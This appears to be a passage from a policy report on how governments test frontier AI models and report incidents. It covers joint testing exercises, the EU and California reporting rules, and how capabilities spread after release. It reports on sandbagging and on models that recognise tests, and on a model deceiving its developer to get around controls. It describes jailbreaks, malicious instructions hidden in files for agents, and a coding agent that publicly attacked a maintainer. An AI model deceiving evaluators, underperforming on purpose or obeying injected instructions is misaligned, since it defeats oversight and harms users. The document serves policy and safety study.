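Two laboratories whose tests differ only in the number of attempts allowed could disagree about whether a model is dangerous. Suppose the threshold is 50% of tasks, and the model has a 10% chance of solving any task in a single attempt. Laboratory A allows one attempt per task, so the model solves about 10% of the tasks and falls below the threshold. Laboratory B allows ten independent attempts and counts a task as solved if any of them succeeds. The chance that all ten fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the model solves about 65% of the tasks and exceeds the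 threshold.

| When a task counts as solved | Expected score | 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The only attempt succeeds | 10% | not crossed |
| At least one of five attempts succeeds | 41% | not crossed |
| At least one of ten attempts succeeds | 65% | crossed |
| Most of ten attempts succeed | under 0.1% | not crossed |

The better rule depends on the attacker, so neither laboratory has made a mistake. A hacker can often try ten times with little effort and see when an attempt works, so B's rule is more realistic for the hospital scenario. Somebody trying to grow a pathogen might spend weeks on each attempt and be unable to tell which of ten sets of instructions is right, in which case single attempts would be a better guide.

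The laboratories also can't convert one score into the other without the detailed results. The 65% figure assumes that attempts are independent and that all the tasks are equally hard. If the model always solved one task in ten and always failed the other nine, it would score 10% under both rules. Real models are somewhere in between. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave two models ten attempts at each of 79 hacking tasks. One model both succeeded and failed on 57% of the tasks, and the other on 49%. Counting a task as solved after any success would therefore raise their scores by 57 and 49 points, compared with requiring ten successes out of ten.

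### The Network and its members

The national institutes cooperate through the Network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They originally called it the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and adopted the present name, which omits "safety", at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement, with Britain as coordinator.

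China is the most important country outside the Network. Members can download and test Chinese companies' open-weight models without needing permission, but no Chinese institute has helped design the joint exercises. If the Network warned China about a model, Chinese officials would have some of the same reasons to doubt the warning as country B. India, which hosted the 2026 summit, is not a member either.

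The International Network of AI Safety Institutes issued its *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) at its first meeting. Members agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive and reproducible, involve people outside government, and be repeated regularly. The statement mentions thresholds only as an example of the criteria an assessment might use. Each member keeps "flexibility" to conduct and adapt its own assessments, so one could find a model too dangerous and another could approve it while both comply with the statement.

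### Three scores for one model

In the weeks before that meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot exercise to test Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, all three used the same public tests of school mathematics and reading comprehension. The reading test includes questions that can't be answered from the text, to see whether the model makes up an answer.

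| Institute | Mathematics (% correct) | Reading (score out of 100) | Instructions for the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Basic, with four worked examples |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 | Basic, without examples |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning |

The mathematics scores differed for technical reasons. The teams shared their code and the model's full answers, and found that they had set different limits on answer length and used different methods to pick out the final number from the text. Once they fixed this, Singapore's score rose by more than six points.

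The reading scores differed because the teams had made different choices. The American team spent extra time improving its instructions and got a better performance from the same model. The scores were 9.4 points apart, although Britain reported a margin of error of 0.4 points and the United States 0.3. These margins cover only the chance variation within one laboratory's method, so they can give a false impression of precision when another laboratory would have used a different one. With a threshold of 80, only the American institute would have raised an alarm.

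The pilot is the clearest comparison of separate national tests, but the members acknowledged that its mathematics and reading tests were probably too simple to tell strong models apart. They chose these tests to practise working together, and none of them measured a dangerous capability. Harder tasks leave more room for skilful elicitation, so the gaps between laboratories could well be larger on a test of dangerous capabilities.

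More encouragingly, technical staff met weekly, read the same transcripts, and found the cause of the mathematics gap during the two-month exercise. A and B could resolve a dispute the same way if each let the other see its code and records.

### Harm in ten languages

The American institute also tested Llama in fourteen languages during the pilot. The model did far better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili, which raised the question of whether safeguards are also weaker in some languages. In 2025, the Network tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how members translated more than 6,000 prompts about violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy and intellectual property, along with "jailbreaks", attempts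 to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards.

Singapore ran the main tests, and institutes whose staff knew each language judged the answers. The two models gave acceptable answers 85.1% and 73.7% of the time on average. Results in other languages were generally within 10 to 15 percentage points of those in English. Jailbreak protection was the weakest, especially outside English. The Korean institute looked at 127 cases in which a jailbreak worked in only one of two languages. In 29 of them it worked only in English, and in the other 98 it worked only in Korean, so testing in English alone would have missed those 98.

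A third AI model also judged the answers, and Vij and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of the human reviewers. The AI and human verdicts differed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15% of the Telugu ones and more than 5% in four other languages. Most often, the tested model had given a warning followed by harmful information, and the AI judge had treated the warning as enough. The human verdicts were also an imperfect standard, because four Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another and reviewers sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same answer again.

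Some disagreements came from differences between countries rather than from error. One prompt asked for help that would infringe the copyright in T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian reviewers pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so a helpful answer there would be harmless. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, applies the same idea to weapons and cyberattacks. How much an answer helps an attacker may depend on local infrastructure, institutions and regulations. For example, instructions for disabling one type of industrial controller would be much more dangerous in a country whose power stations use it.

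Better testing can't remove such differences, and governments shouldn't want it to. They could agree on how to measure what a model can do and still let each country assess what that ability would mean on its own territory.

### Testing agents

The third exercise tested agents, AI systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. The Network published the results at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The United States does not appear among the participants in this exercise or the multilingual one, though its institute had adapted one of the hacking tests the others used.

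Singapore led the half of the exercise that covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Members gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal, some were innocent requests with a malicious instruction hidden in a file, and some were innocent but easy to handle carelessly. Seah and colleagues report that one model behaved safely in 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other in 14% to 35%. These rates are lower than those in the multilingual exercise, although the models and tasks differed.

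AI judges were also worse at assessing agents than conversations. One disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%. They were usually too lenient. In one task, the user asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as innocent. If a laboratory relied on such a judge, whether a model crossed a threshold could easily depend on which judge it chose. The human scores are not entirely consistent either. One model's safety rate in English is 57.1% in the chapter on Farsi but 60% in the chapter on French.

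Agents sometimes seemed safer in Farsi than in English because they were less likely to carry out malicious instructions hidden in a file. But the Canadian researchers found that the agents often started the harmful task and then failed to use the tools properly. A government that looked only at the score would mistake this failure for safe behavior. The researchers expect the models to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves.

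The other half of the exercise tested hacking. The British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office tested two open-weight models on the 79 tasks mentioned above, from a collection called InterCode, and on 40 professional-level tasks from another called Cybench. They changed one setting at a time to see which settings affected the results.

The choice of test mattered most. With the standard instructions, the stronger model succeeded in about 67% of attempts on InterCode and 10% on Cybench. Both are collections of capture-the-flag tasks, and a government could reasonably describe either as a measure of hacking ability. If the threshold for danger were 50%, a country that used InterCode would classify the model as dangerous, while one that used Cybench would classify it as safe. Changing the instructions, removing a single tool or doubling the token budget made little difference. Raising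 the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, from 0.55 to 1.15 reduced the stronger model's average InterCode score by 39% and hardly affected the other model's.

Faults in the test environment also affected the results. The instructions for one task called a file "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another task needed a file from the internet that the agents' computer could not reach, and both agents failed it every time. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of one model's failures and 13% of the other's. The agents could still have solved most of these tasks in another way, so the faults don't explain all the failures. But the scores probably understate what the models could do.

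The three institutes mostly divided the work instead of repeating one another's runs, so this exercise is better evidence about which settings matter than about how closely countries' results agree. It also covered only two models, both weaker than those available in late 2026. Doubling the token budget might help a current model much more than it helped these two.

### What the July 2026 guidance settles

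The Network (NAAIMES) has since tried to turn this experience into common practice. In February 2026 it issued a list of key practices and open questions, announced in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. In July it completed its first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), for independent evaluators who run existing automated tests on language models. Members agreed on much of how to run and report such a test, but left each evaluator to make the decisions needed to reach a verdict.

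| Part of the test | What members agreed | What each evaluator still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Define what the test should measure before running it | Which harm to study and which test to use |
| Elicitation | Adjust instructions on different questions from those in the final score | How much effort to put in |
| Attempts | Run several per question and record the number | How many to run and how to combine them |
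| Safeguards | Record whether they are on or off, and why | Which version of the model to test |
| Scoring | Apply the same criteria to every model and check AI judges against people | The criteria, and how much error to accept |
| Results | Report the uncertainty and keep full records | What score is dangerous |

In the example with ten attempts, A and B could both follow this guidance fully, yet one would report 10% and the other 65%, each with a note about the number of attempts. Their officials would see immediately why the figures differed, whereas the pilot teams had to work out the cause of the mathematics gap from their code. But the officials would still have to decide which figure to compare with the threshold.

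The guidance would also allow all three reading scores from the pilot. Members agreed that every model should always be scored the same way. They were more flexible about instructions, because a prompt that suits one model may not suit another, and an evaluator measuring what a model can do has to find the instructions that work best for it.

As a rule of thumb, NAAIMES recommends that evaluators use 70% to 80% of a test's questions to adjust their methods and keep the rest for the final score, so that they don't tune the instructions to the questions that count. It notes that larger tests need not follow these percentages. But a test with 79 tasks would have only 16 to 24 left for the final score. If a model solved half of 24 tasks in one attempt each, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. To judge whether a model has crossed a dangerous-capability threshold,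 governments would need either much larger collections of tasks or many more attempts at each.

The document's omissions matter more for an advance agreement. It does not cover how to interpret results, design new tests or try to break a model's safeguards. It also leaves out agents, expert-level assessments and studies of how much a model helps people, though it refers evaluators to other guidance on some of these. Country A's experiment with biology volunteers and the hospital scenario are therefore both outside its scope. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute's account of that month's Seoul meeting, reports that members plan further guidance, particularly on agents.

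So the Network is still a long way from a common pass mark. To set one, its members would have to make the choices in the table's last column together, with authority from their governments, since a scientific institute can't commit a country to act on a result. The existing guidance would still be useful as the basis for a standard form to accompany a warning. If A's laboratory had recorded all the settings on the list, B could repeat the test without asking how A had done it.

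### Access, secrecy and worn-out tests

Most of the models in the joint exercises were open-weight, but the institutes need developers' permission to test the newest closed models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that Britain's institute has no legal power to demand access and relies on companies' goodwill. In September 2026, according to press reports they cite, the White House asked leading American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and access returned after 17 days.

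The interruption lasted only 17 days, but if a developer had already fixed its release date, a delay that long could use up more than half of the 20 working days that the EU Code suggests as a minimum for most evaluations. It also showed that country B's government can stop country A from examining a model even when the company is willing. Even after the model went on sale, A would normally get only the version with safeguards unless the developer helped.

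Even when evaluators have full access, a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* explains that some models can deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, or appear more cooperative than they are. Agents in the fraud exercise sometimes gave signs of recognising that their surroundings were simulated. One created a false identity and then advised the user to treat "such simulations" responsibly. NAAIMES recommends that evaluators report such remarks, and warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Repeating an experiment is therefore less reassuring than usual, because a model that hides an ability from A's laboratory may also hide it from B's, and two matching low scores would then be no evidence of safety.

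*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a UK AISI study, found in December that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Testing can also be risky. UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after an incident of its own. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that the institute could not resume most of its testing until around the start of October.

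Secrecy makes it harder to settle disagreements. The pilot teams could read the model's answers together, but in a test of help with biological weapons, the answers might be dangerous. The Canadian institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED), discusses this problem. As UK AISI summarises it, the paper recommends that evaluators explain their purpose and methods openly but withhold sensitive material, such as test questions about weapons and ways around safeguards. That is sensible for publication, but between governments it would leave B with a score it can't check, unless a few cleared scientists from both countries could read the full records in a secure place.

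Tests also become less useful over time. When a model gets 96% of school mathematics questions right, the test can hardly distinguish it from a better one. Developers or their software may also add questions they find online to training data, and a high score might then show only that the model has seen the answers. NAAIMES advises keeping questions or answers private to reduce this risk. But a joint test requires several countries to hold the same questions, and each additional holder could leak them.

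A threshold that refers to a score on one named test will therefore not last long. Governments could prepare replacement tests and run the old and new ones on the same models for a while. If models that scored 50% on the old test typically scored 30% on the new one, the threshold could move to 30% without becoming stricter or looser. Governments would need to plan this early, because nobody can make the comparison once every model scores close to 100% on the old test.

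### One standard test or several

*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, describes growing agreement that current evaluations fall short, even among countries with very different approaches to regulation. There is less agreement on whether a common standard is the remedy. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) urged the network's members to work towards consensus on some safety practices. In December 2024, Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation, and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation held a workshop for more than 20 specialists. Concordia AI's summary concludes that formal testing standards "may be premature" and that researchers would learn more from letting different approaches develop. It also recommends jointly building open collections of tests.

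A standard test would settle which result counts, and it would be cheaper for small institutes, which can't develop a full set of weapons tests themselves. But everyone would miss the same dangers, developers would prepare their models for the test, and officials might keep using it after it stopped being useful.

The joint exercises suggest that governments need both to run the same test in several laboratories and to check the test itself by other means. Singapore's low mathematics score came from a fault in the set-up, which the teams noticed because two other laboratories had run the same test. But the wrong file name in the hacking task would have misled every laboratory that used that task. Only a different test, or somebody reading the transcripts, could have shown that the model was better than its score. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several national institutes, including the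 American one, already use Inspect, the British institute's testing program. This makes their results easier to compare, but a bug in Inspect could affect all of them in the same way.

Governments would also need a rule for combining results that differ. An average would be a poor choice, because most of the faults described above, including poor instructions, short token limits, broken tasks and sandbagging, make a model score below its real ability. An attacker needs only one method that works, so the American reading score of 82.7 is better evidence of what Llama could do than the British score of 73.3. However, leaked questions and cheating, such as finding the answer in a file the testers left behind, can raise a score. It would make sense to act on the higher score if the transcripts show that the model really solved the tasks, and to confirm it with new questions, since the highest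 of several scores may be partly due to luck.

The view that standards are premature was reasonable in 2024 and still holds for a full set of tests covering every risk, but it is less convincing for simple conventions. Governments only need to use the same number of attempts, even if scientists never agree on the ideal number. A and B could agree on a small core test for hacking, with safeguards off, ten attempts at each task and a fixed token budget, and review these settings every few months. Each laboratory would also run a test of its own choice, and an alarm from either test would lead to a joint retest.

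China could take part without joining the Network. The first trial could use an open-weight model, which laboratories in Beijing, London and Washington can all download.

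## Whether reporting rules would catch real incidents

A test can only find dangers that somebody thought to test for. Governments learn about many others only after something has gone wrong, and usually only if the company involved tells them. The European Union and California now require some companies to report such incidents.

### What companies must report

Only one of the two reporting duties in the EU's AI Act applies so far. It requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most powerful ones, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later.

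The other duty covers high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants. It was due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed it in July. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws. The amendments also change who receives many of these reports. Under the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will usually report to the AI Office instead of a national regulator. The AI Office must then promptly inform the regulator in the country where the company or its representative is based.

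The EU's Code of Practice specifies how many days "without undue delay" means. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, sets out the Code's deadlines alongside those of California's SB 53.

| | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers that signed the Code | Developers of models above 10²⁶ training operations |
| To whom | AI Office | California's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police if lives are in imminent danger |
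| Deadline | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury; otherwise 15 days |
| Follow-up | Updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution | An amended report, if the developer chooses |

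ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that signatories to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure even if they only reasonably suspect that their model caused it. Developers that have not signed the Code, such as Meta, must still report serious incidents but can show in other ways that they comply.

California's law applies to fewer events. The copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

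- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, causes actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

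Under SB 53, deception by a model is the only kind of critical safety incident that doesn't require actual harm. The 24-hour deadline applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents, so it doesn't extend reporting to other harmless events. The law also covered very few companies at first. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) found in January that only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have trained a model large enough to be covered, though other companies have probably done so since.

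Neither law guarantees that a warning will reach other countries. California's officials may pass reports to the state legislature, the governor, state agencies and the federal government, but the law doesn't mention foreign governments. The AI Act lets the Commission and EU member states share confidential information with regulators outside the EU with whom they have a confidentiality arrangement, but doesn't require them to.

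### Eight criteria and ten incidents

The most direct attempt to find out whether such rules work is by Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, which considers the law as it stood in April 2026. The researchers wanted to know when an incident in one country should lead to an international response. They collected 27 possible criteria from AI laws, incident databases and the rules of other fields, including health and finance, and reduced them to eight. Officials would apply these in order:

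1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Is the incident outside the scope of the rules, for example because it is military?
3. Did AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did a model's weights leak, or did a developer lose control? If so, escalate immediately, without waiting for harm.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, assess them together.
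5. Has a recognised type of harm occurred, and does it reach at least level 4 on a five-level scale of severity?
6. Does containing the incident require international coordination?
7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Did a near miss reveal a weakness that other developers or countries share?

Officials label an incident "escalate" if it meets the third criterion or is both severe and spreading across borders. Less severe cases with international relevance, including near misses, get an "alert" so that governments can share information. Officials discard the rest.

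The researchers then asked, for each of ten cases, what evidence was available at different times and which criterion would have decided the result. They also varied details, such as how many countries an incident affected or what data the developer had, to see when the result would change.

| Incident | Result | Deciding criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-linked hackers used the coding tool Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure | Escalate | 3 |
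| Grok users made sexualised images of real people | Escalate | 4 and 5 |
| Security researchers got into an exposed database of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | 8 |
| Chatbot users showed signs of serious mental illness | Escalate | 4 and 5 |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert | Not stated |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged ricin plot, with AI's role unconfirmed | Discard | 1, apparently |
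| Israel's military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard | 2 |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to alert authorities to a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | 1, apparently |
| Russian military intelligence funded influence campaigns with AI-made fake news | Escalate | 4, 6 and 7 |
| A pro-Russian network planted disinformation for chatbots to learn | Escalate | 4, 6 and 7 |

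Five cases led to escalation, two to an alert and three to neither. Gomez and colleagues don't count how many incidents each criterion caught or missed, but their descriptions show that the fourth criterion contributed to four of the five escalations. A framework that assessed every event separately might have escalated only the espionage case.

Some of the results are open to question. The conditions in the third criterion, as summarised, do not obviously cover hackers who misuse a model that its developer can still shut off. The Grok and mental health cases passed the severity test, although neither reached level 4 in any category of harm. Both scored 3 in several categories, but the framework has no rule for adding these scores up, so a stricter official could have refused to escalate either case.

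The framework excluded the school shooting because AI had not caused the attack, even though the company allegedly had the warning signs in its own systems. It also excluded the ricin plot, which would have gone straight to escalation if investigators had confirmed that a model gave significant help. It would be safer to keep such a case open and reassess it as evidence arrives, as the health regulations require for uncertain outbreaks.

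### What the rules fail to see

In Gomez and colleagues' account, a trigger is the last of three layers. The other two are the data somebody needs to notice an event and the definitions used to classify it and judge how serious it is. If either is missing, a better trigger won't help.

Pooling every developer's data could still miss some incidents. The Russian campaigns left no signal in any developer's systems, according to *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*. National intelligence services, journalists and independent auditors uncovered them, so an incident channel would need to take reports from these sources as well as from companies.

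The definitions in current laws also miss harms that appear only when many small events are added up. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. The researchers rate a single image at level 2 or 3 and all of them together at 4 or 5. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by the damage from "a single incident" and has no rule for combining several incidents. The EU's financial regulations do better because they require banks and other financial firms to group computer failures that share a root cause and report them together if the total is serious enough.

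Other harms have no clear beginning or end. OpenAI's own figures suggest that around 500,000 ChatGPT users a week, or 0.07% of the total, show signs of serious mental health problems such as psychosis or mania, though the figures don't show that the chatbot caused them. A reporting rule that required a distinct event would never be triggered by a harm like this, while one that required only that harm was occurring in several countries would be triggered every week, and officials would soon ignore it.

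Gomez and colleagues propose borrowing a method from finance, where firms record their usual losses from fraud and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. Suppose 7 in every 10,000 chatbot users normally show signs of serious illness, and a developer must report any monthly rise of more than 2 in that figure. If an update pushed the figure to 12, the developer would have to report the increase. But if the figure rose by 1 every month, it would reach 19 after a year, or about 1.4 million people, without triggering a report. The rule would need a fixed ceiling as well as a limit on sudden changes. Companies would also have to measure the same thing. OpenAI counts signs of mental illness, while Anthropic has studied conversations that could undermine users' ability to think and act for themselves.

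Some legal tests are too difficult to apply in the time available. Under the AI Act, a serious incident includes an infringement of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Suppose a company learns that employers using its model have been rejecting women more often than men. Whether this is illegal discrimination depends on the jobs, the reasons for the rejections and the employers' justification, and a court might take years to decide. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* recommends choosing a measurable substitute beforehand. A rule could, for instance, require the company to report if women passed the screening at less than 80% of the rate for men, which the company could calculate in an afternoon.

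California's thresholds of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage are easy to apply but would exclude many harmful incidents, such as a breach that caused documented psychological harm to 10,000 people. The EU's rules for financial firms use several lower thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients, a disruption of more than 24 hours, or effects in at least two EU countries.

Gomez and colleagues also criticise both laws for waiting until harm is confirmed. This is true of the AI Act's own definition, but the Code of Practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting stolen weights, whatever the thieves do next. California's law leaves a slightly wider gap than they describe. They cite its whistleblower section, which also counts a theft that damages property, but the section on company reports requires death or injury.

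### One theft under three sets of rules

An invented case shows how much these differences matter. A developer has signed the EU Code and trained its model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. On day 0 it discovers that somebody has copied the weights. On day 6, criminals use the stolen model to shut down hospital computers in three countries, causing $40 million in damage but no known injuries. On day 20 a patient dies because of the disruption, and the developer learns that the attackers used its model.

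| | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 | The eight criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0: theft | Report by day 5 | No report | Escalate immediately |
| Day 6: hospitals shut down | Possibly another report by day 8 | No report | Already escalated |
| Day 20: a patient dies | Report the death by day 30 | Report by day 35 | Already escalated |

The AI Office would hear about the theft before the attack if the developer used its full five days. California's emergency office might hear a month after the attack. Even then, a lawyer could argue that the death resulted from the criminals' decisions rather than the theft. The eight criteria give the earliest answer, but no law requires anyone to follow them, and they set no deadline in hours.

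The EU entry for day 6 is uncertain because the AI Act covers only serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If the hospitals restored their systems within three days, the developer could argue that the disruption did not qualify. A developer that had not signed the Code might also claim that the theft alone was not a serious incident, and the AI Office could then wait almost as long as California for a report.

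Country A's experiment with biology volunteers harmed nobody, so neither law would require a report of it. The third criterion covers help with biological weapons, but Gomez and colleagues intend it for help that a developer observes in real use, not in a test. Governments get some test results by other routes. Signatories of the EU Code submit a safety report to the AI Office before they release a model, and large Californian developers regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. But these are the companies' own results, so an advance agreement would need a separate rule for dangerous findings by a government laboratory.

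### Would 72 hours be better?

The GCSP commentary proposes a common reporting deadline of about 72 hours for a list of incidents that includes the theft of weights, harmful autonomous cyberattacks, failures of biological safeguards, deception that bypasses safety measures, and significant loss of control. New York's RAISE Act, which has the same deadline, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Kodama and Chen.

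The commentary argues that a 72-hour deadline would match existing practice in aviation, nuclear power and public health, but neither the nuclear convention nor the health regulations use a 72-hour limit. A uniform 72-hour deadline would also allow a day more than the EU Code does for attacks on infrastructure, and two days more than California does when lives are in immediate danger. Seventy-two hours would make more sense as an upper limit, with shorter deadlines for emergencies.

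Changing the definition of an incident would matter more than changing the deadline. In the invented case, California would receive its report by day 35. With a 72-hour deadline and the current definition, the report would arrive by day 23, more than two weeks after the attack on the hospitals. If California kept its 15-day deadline but counted the theft itself as an incident, the report would be due by day 15. With both changes, it would be due by day 3, before the attack.

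Developers can't be expected to understand an attack fully within 72 hours, but they can report it before they do. California's form asks only for the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. The EU Code's fuller requirements, such as a root cause analysis, could follow. Governments would also have to agree when the 72 hours begin. Otherwise, a cautious legal department could spend weeks confirming its suspicions before starting the count.

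### Too many reports and too few

A short deadline encourages companies to report before they know whether something matters, and a broad definition makes this worse. The GCSP list also includes "behaviors outside intended limits", which could describe much of what chatbots routinely do.

Suppose a broad rule brings an office 1,000 reports a week, five of which describe serious dangers, and the office has staff to examine 100. If it can't tell the reports apart at first sight, it will examine a serious one only about once every two weeks. A narrower rule that produced 80 reports a week and missed one of the five dangers would let the office examine the other four. Asking for more reports can therefore mean finding fewer dangers, unless the office can sort them quickly. The alert category helps because it lets governments share a minor case without anyone having to act on it. Grouping reports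 with the same cause would further reduce the number to examine.

Underreporting is probably the greater risk for now, because the companies that know the most about a developing danger have some of the strongest reasons not to disclose it. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) give four reasons a company might not report. Reporting could reveal its trade secrets, damage its reputation, expose it to lawsuits, and put it at a disadvantage to competitors that don't report. They also warn that a duty to disclose test results could discourage companies from testing thoroughly, since less testing would leave them with less to disclose.

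Existing laws partly address companies' reasons for not reporting. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the European Commission has said a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. But California's maximum fine for failing to report an incident is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, since a developer only counts as large if that revenue exceeds $500 million. A company worried about its reputation or a major lawsuit might prefer to risk the fine.

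Kolt and colleagues suggest legally protecting companies that report incidents and sanctioning those that misreport. The protection should cover the reporting and not the original negligence, or a careless company could escape liability by reporting. They would also let companies share incidents with competitors anonymously, while trusted government bodies would know who was involved. Employees and the public need a way to report too. California accepts reports from the public, and both California and the EU protect employees who disclose certain dangers. Under the EU Code, signatories must also look for incidents in press reports, research papers and databases, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

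It is too early to judge how honestly companies report in California. The state's first summary of the incidents it has reviewed is due on 1 January 2027, and the law requires the summary to be anonymous and aggregated. A low number of reported incidents could mean that few occurred, that the definition excluded most of them, or that companies did not report them.

### What a tabletop test can prove

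One clear example is enough to show that a rule has a gap. SB 53, for instance, doesn't require a report of stolen weights until somebody is hurt. Walking through a case also shows which facts officials would lack at each stage, and Gomez and colleagues' exercise is most useful for this.

The exercise can't show how often the researchers' framework would work. They chose the ten incidents to cover different types of risk, not at random, and the two Russian cases share an entry in the incident database. Even if ten randomly chosen incidents had all led to the right decision, the framework could plausibly still fail about a quarter of the time. All ten cases had also come to public attention, so the exercise provides no evidence about incidents that no one noticed. It also included no routine faults or harmless oddities, so it can't measure how many false alarms the criteria would produce.

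The researchers also applied their own criteria, and they accept that other assessors might judge the cases differently. They did not score the EU and Californian laws on each of the ten incidents. Their criticisms of those laws come from comparing the legal texts with the criteria, so the exercise doesn't show what share of real incidents either law would catch.

Governments could run a better trial at fairly low cost. Officials from several countries would separately review the same files, which would contain a few serious incidents among many ordinary faults, and would see only what was known on each date. Their answers would show how many serious incidents they missed and how many false alarms they raised. If officials in Tokyo escalated the stolen model on day 0 and officials in Ottawa waited until the patient died, the two governments would know which part of the rule to rewrite.

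## How fast a dangerous capability spreads after release

A prompt warning is useful only if governments have time to act before the same capability is available elsewhere without safeguards. How much time they have depends on how the developer deploys the model. It may use the model only internally, sell access through an app or programming interface, or publish the weights for anyone to download. Rivals may also build a model with the same capability, whatever the original developer decides.

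### Four routes out of the laboratory

| Route | Who can see it | Who can limit it | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use inside the developer | The home government, if the developer informs it | The home government, and any country that hosts the servers | The developer, or its home government by order |
| App or programming interface | Any government that can buy access | Each government on its own territory | The developer, or its home government by order |
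| Downloadable weights | Every government, once the weights are public | The home government, before publication | Nobody |
| Imitation by rivals | The rival's home government, and others after release | The rival's home government | Depends on how the rival releases its model |

If the company in country B had kept its biology model for its own researchers, country A would have known only what country B chose to share, and country B itself might have known very little. A model kept for internal use can still affect other countries, for instance if thieves copy its weights.

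Governments have the most options when a model is available only through an app or interface. The developer controls the servers the model runs on, so it can watch for misuse, ban users, strengthen the safeguards or switch the model off. Country A can block the service at home, as Malaysia and Indonesia did with Grok, but determined users can disguise their location. Only the developer or Country B's government can stop the service everywhere.

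Publishing the weights ends this control permanently, even if a government orders a download site to remove the files. The largest models need expensive computers, so governments could also ask cloud companies not to run a particular model, but that would help only for a limited time. A 2025 analysis listed on *Open-weight models*, a page by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year.

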